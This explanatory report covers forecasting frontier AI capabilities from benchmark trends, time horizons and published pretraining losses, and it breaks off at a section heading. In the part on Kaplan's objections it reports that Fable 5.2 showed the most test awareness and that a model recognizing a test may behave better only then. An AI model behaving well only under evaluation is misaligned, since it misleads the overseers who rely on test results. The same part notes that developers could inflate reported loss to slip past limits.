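A gradual change in the lag is harder to recognize because it looks like a change in the rate of progress. If the lag shrinks steadily from four months to one over a year, outsiders see 15 months of hidden progress in 12 months, and the public trend rises by 17.5 points instead of 14. This can't continue for long, since the lag can't fall below zero. A forecaster who mistakes it for faster progress will predict too much progress once the lag stops shrinking.

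If the hidden models start improving faster, outsiders can't see the change in public scores until the lag L has passed. Suppose the lag is three months and the hidden pace doubles on July 1, from 14 to 28 points a year. Public scores stay on the old trend line until October 1, while the hidden models' lead grows from 3.5 to 7 points. In mid-November the public frontier is still less than two points above the old line, within the ordinary scatter. It doesn't reach 3.5 points above the line until January, six months after the change.

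### How often the trend has broken

The ECI trend has broken at least once since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the record rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced them in September 2024. The trend line for reasoning models also starts about 4.7 points above the older one. Extending the older line to June 2026 gives about 144 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. That error is much larger than any plausible change in the release lag would cause.

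The date of the break depends on the method. In an earlier analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI searched by computer for the best-fitting date and found April 2024, with progress speeding up from about 8 to 15 points a year. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, which excludes September 2024. This is probably because the analysis forced the two trend lines to meet. If the real trend jumped in September, connected lines can only follow it by bending earlier.

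For its April 2026 report, Epoch also checked whether a smooth upward curve fits better than two straight lines. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past data and measured how well each predicted scores over the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and other models did best overall on the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, but lead to very different forecasts a few years out. The test also somewhat favored the separate lines, because its designers already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend, and nobody could have chosen that split in August 2024.

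An index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

Growth in time horizons has sped up more than once. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a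 little over threefold when they double every 210 days.

The choice between these trends matters less for the next release than for models a year away. The best public models in November had horizons of up to 27 hours. Three months later, that would grow to 48 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 36 hours if they double every seven months. A year after November, the two estimates are 270 and 89 hours.

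Part of the historical trend comes from the way the time-horizon scale works. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons were in this range from early 2023, when GPT-4's was about five minutes, until late 2024. Horizons have grown faster since leaving it, so this effect can't explain the recent acceleration, and real progress may have sped up more than the doubling times suggest.

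The human timings are a weaker point. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included. ErnestScribbler reworked the timings and found that the doubling time barely changed, but could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the doubling time could be wrong.

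A forecast from January 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a horizon prediction has failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra recalls that the best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She predicted 24 hours by then, with the middle 60% of her distribution between 15 and 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. Yet METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction.

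METR changed its tasks between February and November, so its time horizons of 12 hours and 27 hours for those months are not directly comparable. Together they would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice what METR reports. The February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecaster should fit the trend to horizons from a single version of the test.

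### One speed-up per company

An industry-wide trend can appear to accelerate repeatedly even if each company speeds up only once. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 129 in August 2024 to 143 that December, as it released its first reasoning models (o1-preview and o1-mini in September, and the full o1 in December). Anthropic sped up later. Its best score rose by about 9 points a year from February to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. METR, in its analysis of the AECI, also dates Anthropic's acceleration to October 2025.

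The public record follows whichever company is ahead, so it can show another company's speed-up late. Suppose that two companies start level and both improve by 6 points a year. Company A speeds up to 14 points a year in September 2024. Company B speeds up to 26 points a year in October 2025, when it is nearly 9 points behind, and needs almost nine more months to catch up. The record doesn't show Company B's speed-up until the summer of 2026, even if neither company delays its releases. Anthropic followed a similar course, taking the ECI record with Fable 5 in June 2026 after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had held it since September 2024.

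If this account is right, the record should follow a straight line at the pace of the fastest company once the leading companies have all made their one change of pace. Extrapolating an ever-steeper curve would then be a mistake. A company that speeds up later will narrow the gap but may not change the record.

Epoch's scores only partly support the account. Google DeepMind's best score rose at about 13 points a year between March and November 2025 and at less than half that rate over the next nine months, though its later releases were mostly cheaper Flash models. OpenAI may have sped up twice. Its best score rose at about 11 points a year from after the 2024 jump until GPT-5 in August 2025, then at about 16 points a year until April 2026, and its pretraining loss began to fall faster early in 2026. These rates depend heavily on the choice of endpoint models.

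Whether more speed-ups are likely depends on what caused the earlier ones. A company can adopt reasoning models only once, but if AI is speeding up the research itself, each better model could raise the pace again. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of Anthropic's recent gain but has no decisive evidence.

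### Whether compute limits the trend

Progress may slow because reinforcement learning started from a small base. Epoch AI estimates that for o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI used about a tenth as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Three months later, a slide at xAI's launch of Grok 4 implied that the model used equal amounts for both, though Epoch thinks the true share for reinforcement learning was lower. A developer can raise reinforcement learning compute from a tenth of pretraining compute to an equal amount only once. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute, unless the developer cuts back on pretraining. If the rapid growth in reinforcement learning caused the faster trend, later generations should improve more slowly.

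The models of 2026 don't show such a slowdown. The ECI record rose about 15 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, slightly above the trend, and METR's latest doubling time is the shortest so far. Other companies may still have been increasing the share of reinforcement learning in their training, or other improvements may have kept up the pace. The argument could still prove right later, but its forecast for the generation after Grok 4 was wrong.

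Limits based on compute are also unreliable because efficiency changes a lot between generations. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter as many, and scores 14.5 points higher on the ECI. Epoch also estimates that GPT-5 used about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute, and GPT-5 scores 3 points higher. The estimates are rough, but even the low end of the range for GPT-4 is above the figure for gpt-oss-120b.

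Ruan and colleagues represent such differences with θ and ν, which are specific to each model family. A ceiling calculated from one family's efficiency therefore doesn't apply to the next. Pimpale and colleagues similarly argue that predictions from compute within a family are too low because they leave out later advances in algorithms.

### Predicting Claude Fable 5.2

Extrapolation can be tested on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, because its score is known. Two days after the release, Epoch AI's newsletter, the *Epoch Brief*, put the model at 174 on the ECI. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released in early September.

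The main backtest fits a line to the record-setting models released before November. A fit to Epoch's 13 models alone predicts 167.9 for November 9, which is 6.1 points too low. Adding GPT-6 Astra raises the prediction to 169.0, still 5 points too low, an error equal to more than four months of progress at the trend rate. The table compares this with other possible forecasts from the same public data.

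| Method | Forecast for November 9 | Actual score minus forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the 13 record-setters up to June 2026 | 167.9 | 6.1 |
| The same line with GPT-6 Astra added | 169.0 | 5.0 |
| Line through Anthropic's own best models, September 2025 to June 2026 | 168.1 | 5.9 |
| Line through record-setters since October 2025, with GPT-6 Astra | 171.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra's score plus two months at 14 points a year | 171.5 | 2.5 |

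Every forecast was too low. The one with the smallest error benefits from hindsight, because someone would choose October 2025 as the starting point only if they already suspected a change then. Anthropic's speed-up was a reason to fit its models separately, but doing so hardly helped. Extrapolating from the latest record was much more accurate than extending the long line. GPT-6 Astra was already almost four points above that line, and the least-squares fit counted most of the difference as scatter.

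A shorter release lag can't easily explain the whole 5-point error. At 14 points a year, the lag would have had to fall by more than four months. Anthropic released Fable 5 at most about four months after its staff began using Mythos Preview, so even releasing Fable 5.2 immediately would not quite have been enough. Either hidden progress had sped up or the newest model's index score is too high.

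Epoch revises scores when it refits the index. Its earlier analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, but the September 2026 data had them at 153.1 and 153.3, reversing their order. Changes of about a point are too small to explain the miss, but revisions could be larger for scores far from those of the two models that fix the scale, at 130 and 150. If the scale above GPT-5 had stretched by a tenth since September, that alone would add about two points to a score of 174.

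OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 about a week later. Because two companies reached the same level, a fluke with a single model is less likely, though a distortion at the top of the scale would raise both scores. Epoch's 90% interval for November 9 had an upper bound of about 173.9, so the result was just above it. One miss is weak evidence that the slope has changed, but GPT-6 Astra's score was also high. A forecaster in December should start from 174 rather than the old trend line, and allow for a pace well above 14 points a year.

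### When the tests run out

Saturated benchmarks make such a judgment harder. Latent Space reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, a model one unit better than Astra would score 99.1% on the mathematics test, a difference that a few unlucky mistakes could hide. The next model's score on such a test is easy to predict, but the prediction gives little information about how much better the model will be.

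Forecasts also depend on the assumed maximum score. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores on SWE-bench and Cybench could eventually reach 100%. If some problems are faulty or impossible to solve as written, the real curve levels off below 100%, and forecasts near the top are too high. This could explain part of their overestimate on SWE-bench. For its WeirdML index, Epoch AI corrected for both lucky guesses and questions on which a perfect score is unattainable.

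Harder tests can reveal differences between models that saturated tests miss, and weaknesses that a high index score hides. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for its employees. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the ECI score of 174 exactly without knowing whether the model could do that work.

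## Forecasting from the pretraining loss that developers publish

A developer can forecast a large model's pretraining loss before training finishes by training a series of much smaller models and extrapolating from their losses. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures that cover unreleased models, so outsiders can now attempt a rougher version of this forecast.

### How a developer forecasts its own model

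If the training recipe stays the same, loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly following a power law:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b).

L is the final loss and C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because a perfect predictor still couldn't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The developer fits E, a and b to the small runs. If the law holds, plotting the logarithm of L − E against the logarithm of C gives a straight line, which the developer extends to the planned run.

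Suppose E is 0.6, b is 0.05 and a small run has a loss of 1.0. Ten times the compute shrinks the 0.4 above E by 11%, which brings the loss to 0.957. Another factor of ten brings it to 0.918, a slightly smaller drop, and 10,000 times the original compute brings it to 0.852. If a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year and changes nothing else, its loss should therefore fall by a little less each year.

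OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known public example. Shortly after starting the GPT-4 run, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It based the prediction on models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Predicting a task score takes a second step. One common method fits an S-curve to models whose loss and score are both known:

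score = lowest score + (highest score − lowest score) × σ(k × (L₀ − L)).

σ is again the logistic function, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets how steep the curve is. In the middle, a small error in the predicted loss can mean a large error in the score.

For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, directly from compute, without using the loss. The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. OpenAI assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) also follows a power law in compute, and fitted it to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. On another task, judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out,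 OpenAI's models got worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Outsiders can't repeat this procedure without the small runs, and even a power law that fits one training recipe well may not apply to its successor. Outsiders can still plot the published losses against time.

### OpenAI's figures

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should adopt log-perplexity as a shared measure of progress, and disclosed the losses of OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in mid-November, reached 0.761. An unreleased model reached 0.732, according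 to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). These losses mean that GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a 37% chance on (geometric) average, GPT-6.2 Astra 47% and the unreleased model 48%.

The decline accelerated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5. They fitted two connected straight lines and estimated that the lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit, which was sensible because OpenAI dated its released models by their release but had to date this one by when it was evaluated.

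The factor of seven is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Thirteen models are few for locating a break and estimating two slopes. There may be even fewer independent measurements, because GPT-4o and o1 have almost exactly the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model.

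The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which gives OpenAI an estimated hidden lead of 2.2 months at the recent rate of progress, or six months at the average rate since GPT-4o came out in May 2024 (about 0.057 a year). Both estimates cover only pretraining, and OpenAI may still have had months of further training ahead before it could sell a product based on the new model.

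### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). It gives the losses and AECI scores of Claude models since 2023, including three that Anthropic had not released. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.279 in June 2024, and the next two models, through February 2025, had the same loss. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had reached 0.250. The later values in the table come from 机器之心's report, which dates Fable 5.1 to August, although Anthropic released it on September 1.

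| Model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model is the most capable one that Anthropic uses internally. It leads Fable 5.2 by 6.9 AECI points, but the scale has stretched again. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 32 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score is fixed at 130. In these figures, Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, scores 44.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the scale stretched evenly and the two versions score about the same, the November model's lead equals 5 points on the September scale. That is a little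 over four months of progress at Anthropic's old rate, or a little over two months at 1.9 times that rate.

The internal model from September may be the one METR calls Model 4. It is 4.4 points above Opus 5.5 here, and Model 4 was 4.1 points above Opus 5.5 on METR's chart. If they are the same model, Model 4 is still 2.4 points ahead of the public models after the release of Fable 5.2.

The losses also suggest a release lag of about three months. Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, and customers first got a model at that level, Fable 5.2, in November. The August model scored 3.6 AECI points lower than Fable 5.2, although their losses differ by only 0.001. Reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining probably account for most of the difference in scores.

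The table also allows a small test of forecasting scores from loss. A straight line fitted to the four released models rises 0.65 AECI points for every 0.001 drop in loss. It predicts scores of 179.6, 184.2 and 188.1 for the three internal models from their losses alone. These are too high by 3.8, 2.4 and 1.8 points, respectively.

The predictions probably err in the same direction because the released models improved in other ways as their loss fell. The slope of the line includes those other gains, but an internal model may not yet have had the further training that produced them. Even so, the error for the November model was about a quarter of its lead over Fable 5.2. The test is easier than a real forecast because Anthropic scored all seven models in the same fit of the index.

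### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

The cause matters for forecasts more than a few months ahead. If OpenAI has permanently sped up its pretraining research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate, but if it was only making up for lost time, the decline should slow once it has caught up.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and around March 2026 it produced a base model with the code name Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI first solved its pretraining problems and applied the research that had accumulated. It then had far more computing power than its earlier runs had used, and spent it on a series of larger runs. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw infers that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2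 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a developer's largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for another one. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat, and objects that METR did not include it.

The nearly flat loss in the years before 2026 fits this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

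Anthropic's loss kept falling during at least part of the time when OpenAI's was flat. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 16%. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic's fell by 15%. If the best unreleased models are included, both declines are 19%. OpenAI's steep decline therefore reduced its loss by about as much as Anthropic's more gradual one, which is consistent with OpenAI catching up.

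Comparing percentage drops removes any difference in units, but the companies used different texts, and a 15% drop may be harder to achieve on one text than on the other. The comparison also depends on the starting date. From March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, OpenAI's loss fell by 16% and Anthropic's by 24%. However, GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Claude 1, so Anthropic had easier improvements left to make.

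The timing of the decline is harder for gw's account to explain. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so roughly four fifths of the decline since GPT-4o happened in the seven months after its release. If two years of research had arrived at once, the loss should have dropped suddenly around March and then fallen more slowly. The larger runs that gw describes could explain the later decline, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures that would confirm them. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

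At Anthropic, better methods seem to have mattered more than larger training runs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including models that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, which is more than three years older.

AI may also be speeding up the research. Pachocki wrote that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms and could lead to many basic advances in quick succession as early as 2027. This is mostly a prediction and doesn't show that AI caused the decline in 2026. If AI had sped up pretraining research at both companies, Anthropic's loss should also have started falling faster. METR finds that it has in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's loss.

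The evidence for that finding is mixed. Among released Claude models, the loss fell by 0.013 between April and November, or about 0.022 a year, which is almost the same as the average from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. Across the three internal models, it also fell by 0.013, but in only about three months, more than twice as fast. If the internal models are representative, the speed-up is too recent to show up in released models. But with only three models, the faster fall could also be due to differences in their size.

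Catching up probably accounts for much of OpenAI's 7.1-fold acceleration, since Anthropic's loss shows no acceleration nearly as abrupt. The cause hardly matters for forecasting the next release, because OpenAI already has a model with a loss of 0.732. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, reaching that loss from GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken 16 months.

The two accounts diverge during 2027. Pachocki expects models with losses between 0.68 and 0.70 to have new abilities that nobody yet knows how to test for. A public model would reach a loss of 0.70 around April 2027 if the loss keeps falling at the recent rate, or around the end of 2027 if it falls at the average rate since GPT-4o.

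### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki wants developers to use loss, along with other measures, to set common limits on new models. Each company would wait at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to go further. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast the strength of a model after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it alone as a limit.

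His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, although o3 is far more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A forecaster can expect a hidden model with a lower loss than the public model to score somewhat higher, provided that the developer trains it equally well after pretraining, but can't assume that two models with the same loss will have the same scores.

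Kaplan's second concern is that a limit would change how companies train and measure their models. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. Each of these can raise the measured loss without weakening the final product, and the company would lose almost nothing because customers don't pay for a low loss. A developer could look worse on a general index such as the ECI only by selling a worse product or lying about its scores.

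If companies have a reason to report a high loss, a forecaster who takes their figures at face value will underestimate the next model. The losses published so far are less likely to have this bias, since companies trained most of the models before Pachocki proposed any limit. The bias could affect figures from 2027 onward.

Finally, Kaplan expects that a limit applying only to pretraining would push companies toward smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. He cites four models that Anthropic trained the same way after pretraining. In automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining scored better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness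 that it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better only for the test. The shift he predicts would also make loss less useful for forecasting, because more of each model's ability would come from training that the loss doesn't measure.

### Why losses from different models are hard to compare

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the lower loss doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 predicts text better, because Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own private text and units. On the same text, a loss per character is several times smaller than a loss per token, because most tokens are several characters long. Some text is also easier to predict, such as computer code, which is much more repetitive than a novel.

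The units of loss per token can change even within one company. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text as well as before will have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 in GPT-4's units, and OpenAI's flat years would have been less flat than they look. This could not explain the break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

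Researchers can avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Differences in training data are harder to correct for, because a model trained on text that resembles the test set gets a lower loss on it, even if it is no better at anything else. When Patel and Han (2026) compared models trained on different collections of text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed test set.

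OpenAI's test set is all code, and its recent models may have trained on more code than earlier ones. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that may produce some of the gains in pretraining. A larger share of code would lower the loss on OpenAI's test set more than the loss on general text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. thezvi doubts that the shape is an artifact but doesn't rule it out.

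Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on these texts (E in the power law) either. On OpenAI's code, the unreleased model has removed about a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining avoidable loss if E is 0.65, but only 8% if E is 0.4. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and suggests that close to E, a very small drop in loss could bring a very large gain in intelligence. If so, a forecaster who assumes that each 0.01 drop in loss adds the same number of points could badly underestimate the next model.

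### From loss to task scores

Models with lower loss often perform better. Among open base models, researchers have found a close, roughly linear relationship between average benchmark score and how well a model compresses text, measured in bits per character. The relationship is much weaker among models that have had different kinds of training after pretraining.

A model with a lower loss can be less accurate even at predicting the next token. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes when this happens. Suppose that two models repeatedly choose between two tokens. Model A chooses correctly 80% of the time, giving the right token a probability of 0.9 when it succeeds and 0.1 when it fails. Model B chooses correctly only 75% of the time, but gives the right token a probability of 0.7 when it succeeds and 0.4 when it fails. Model A is more accurate but has a higher loss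 (0.54, compared with 0.50 for model B) because it is much more confident when it is wrong. A more confident model gets a lower loss only if its accuracy also rises enough to offset the larger penalty for its mistakes.

The same work proves a more general limit for compact transformers, a class of networks that includes small versions of the usual language model design. If such a model predicts a sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but still makes a mistake. The proof doesn't show how often developers will encounter such sequences, so it is a weaker reason for caution than the large effect of reinforcement learning.

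According to Pachocki, OpenAI's models developed transformative skills in hacking and advanced mathematics below a loss of 0.8, and began to solve long-standing open problems around 0.76. But he matched these abilities to losses after the models had them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test because Pachocki named it in advance, but he did not say which abilities to expect there.

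Index scores also change differently from loss. Techkoll reports no break in the ECI matching the one in OpenAI's loss, possibly because models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A forecaster who expected the sevenfold acceleration to make the ECI rise seven times as fast would have greatly overestimated later scores.

The predicted score of OpenAI's unreleased model therefore depends on which older model the forecast starts from. GPT-6.2 Astra has an AECI score of 176.4. Extending a line from o3 (149 points, loss of 0.902) through GPT-6.2 Astra gives a prediction 5.6 points above Astra's score. Starting from GPT-4.5 (137 points, loss of 0.876) gives a prediction 9.9 points above it. Both predictions may be too high, because some of the earlier gain in score came from OpenAI's other improvements rather than the drop in loss. Ignoring such improvements also led to predictions that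 were too high for all three of Anthropic's internal models.

Researchers have looked for measurements that predict task scores better than loss does. A 2026 proposal uses solutions written by human experts. At each step of a solution, the researchers record how uncertain the model is, where it ranks the token that the expert chose, and whether that token is among its top few guesses, then combine these statistics into a single measure. Loss averaged over general text gives a routine word as much weight as the decisive step of a proof, while the expert solutions focus on the kind of reasoning that the tasks require.

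When the researchers used this measure to rank a varied group of reasoning models, the rank correlation with actual performance was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1. The measure also reliably ranked 25 possible training sets for a larger model, using about a ten-thousandth of the compute that direct evaluation would have needed. In a third test, they predicted accuracy later in training, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

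The 18-fold range is small compared with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered factors of at least 1,000. Outsiders also can't calculate the measure for a hidden model, because it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. A developer could calculate it as easily as loss, because both require only running the finished model over a fixed text.

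## Whether improvements to pretraining add up when combined

Developers usually make several changes between one base model and the next, such as adopting a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights during training), redesigning part of the network and cleaning up the training text. Suppose one change halves the compute needed to reach a given loss and another cuts it to a third. Together they might cut it to a sixth, or they might reduce it little more than the second change does alone. A forecaster who knows the effect of each change exactly can still misjudge the next model by getting their combined effect wrong.

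### Four models and one formula

To find out how two techniques, A and B, combine, a researcher needs four models that are otherwise alike. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither technique | 40% |
| A only | 60% |
| B only | 60% |
| Both | To be measured |

The interaction is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains:

interaction = score(both) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(neither).

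The techniques are additive if the interaction is zero, substitutes if it is negative and complements if it is positive. Someone who has only the first three models has to guess how the fourth performs, and assuming that the techniques add up gives a definite guess only once the scale for measuring performance is specified.

Each technique alone raises the score from 40% to 60%, so if percentage points add, the model with both scores 80%. If the gains add in log-odds instead, the scale used by the ECI's S-shaped curve, each technique multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25. One technique raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, and both raise them to 3.375, which is a score of 77%. If each technique removes a third of the remaining errors, errors fall from 60% to 40% to 27%, and the score is 73%. If the techniques are full substitutes, the second adds nothing and the score stays at 60%.

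Now suppose the real score is 75%. The techniques are then substitutes in percentage points and in log-odds, but complements on the scale of remaining errors. All three descriptions are correct, so a claim that two techniques "stack" means little without a stated scale.

Pretraining researchers usually work with efficiency gains. If technique A cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2, technique B cuts it by a factor of 3, and the effects multiply, the joint gain is 6. Since log(2 × 3) = log 2 + log 3, gains that multiply are additive in log compute. With G for the efficiency gain over the model that has neither technique, the formula becomes

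interaction = log G(both) − log G(A only) − log G(B only).

If two improvements together give a gain of 4 instead of the 6 predicted by multiplying their separate gains, they achieve 77% of the predicted log gain (log 4 ÷ log 6).

### Early tests on word-count models

Around 2000, most language models predicted the next word by counting how often short sequences of words occurred in the training text. Researchers had published many improvements to these models but had seldom tested more than two together. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) combined six of them, using training sets of up to 284 million words. He measured entropy, which is pretraining loss in different units, and found that the improvements were "very roughly additive" on that scale.

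Some pairs of improvements were far from additive. Goodman tried counting sequences of five words instead of three, and the effect depended on the smoothing method, which assigns some probability to sequences that never appeared in training. With an older method, the change made the model worse on small and medium training sets. With a better one, Kneser-Ney smoothing, it gave the largest single gain on large training sets. Most five-word sequences are rare, so counting them helps only if the model handles rare events well.

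Another technique, which kept separate statistics for different types of sentence, retained only about two thirds of its gain in a model that already used five-word sequences. Both techniques spread the same training text over more counts, which leaves fewer examples for each. Overlap can be worse when two techniques exploit the same regularity. A cache raises the probability of words used recently in the text, and word triggers raise the probability of words related to them. According to Goodman, triggers had cut perplexity by about 25% in earlier work, but by only 7% to 15% in models that already had a cache. On a log scale, the gain with a cache was between a quarter and a little over half of the original gain.

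Goodman tuned all the parameters of each combination together, so poor tuning probably didn't cause these overlaps. He also added a model based on sentence structure to a model that groups similar words into clusters, and perplexity fell by 5.3%. As a control, he added the structural model to a cache model of about the same strength as the clustering model, which he assumed captured unrelated information, and perplexity fell by 8.8%. He concluded that very roughly 40% of the structural model's gain overlapped with clustering. By the same method, its overlap with five-word sequences was only 6%.

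These pairs suggest that a forecaster should consider what each technique contributes before choosing a discount. Using the same discount for every pair would have been wrong for most of Goodman's pairs.

### Removing four changes from a small transformer

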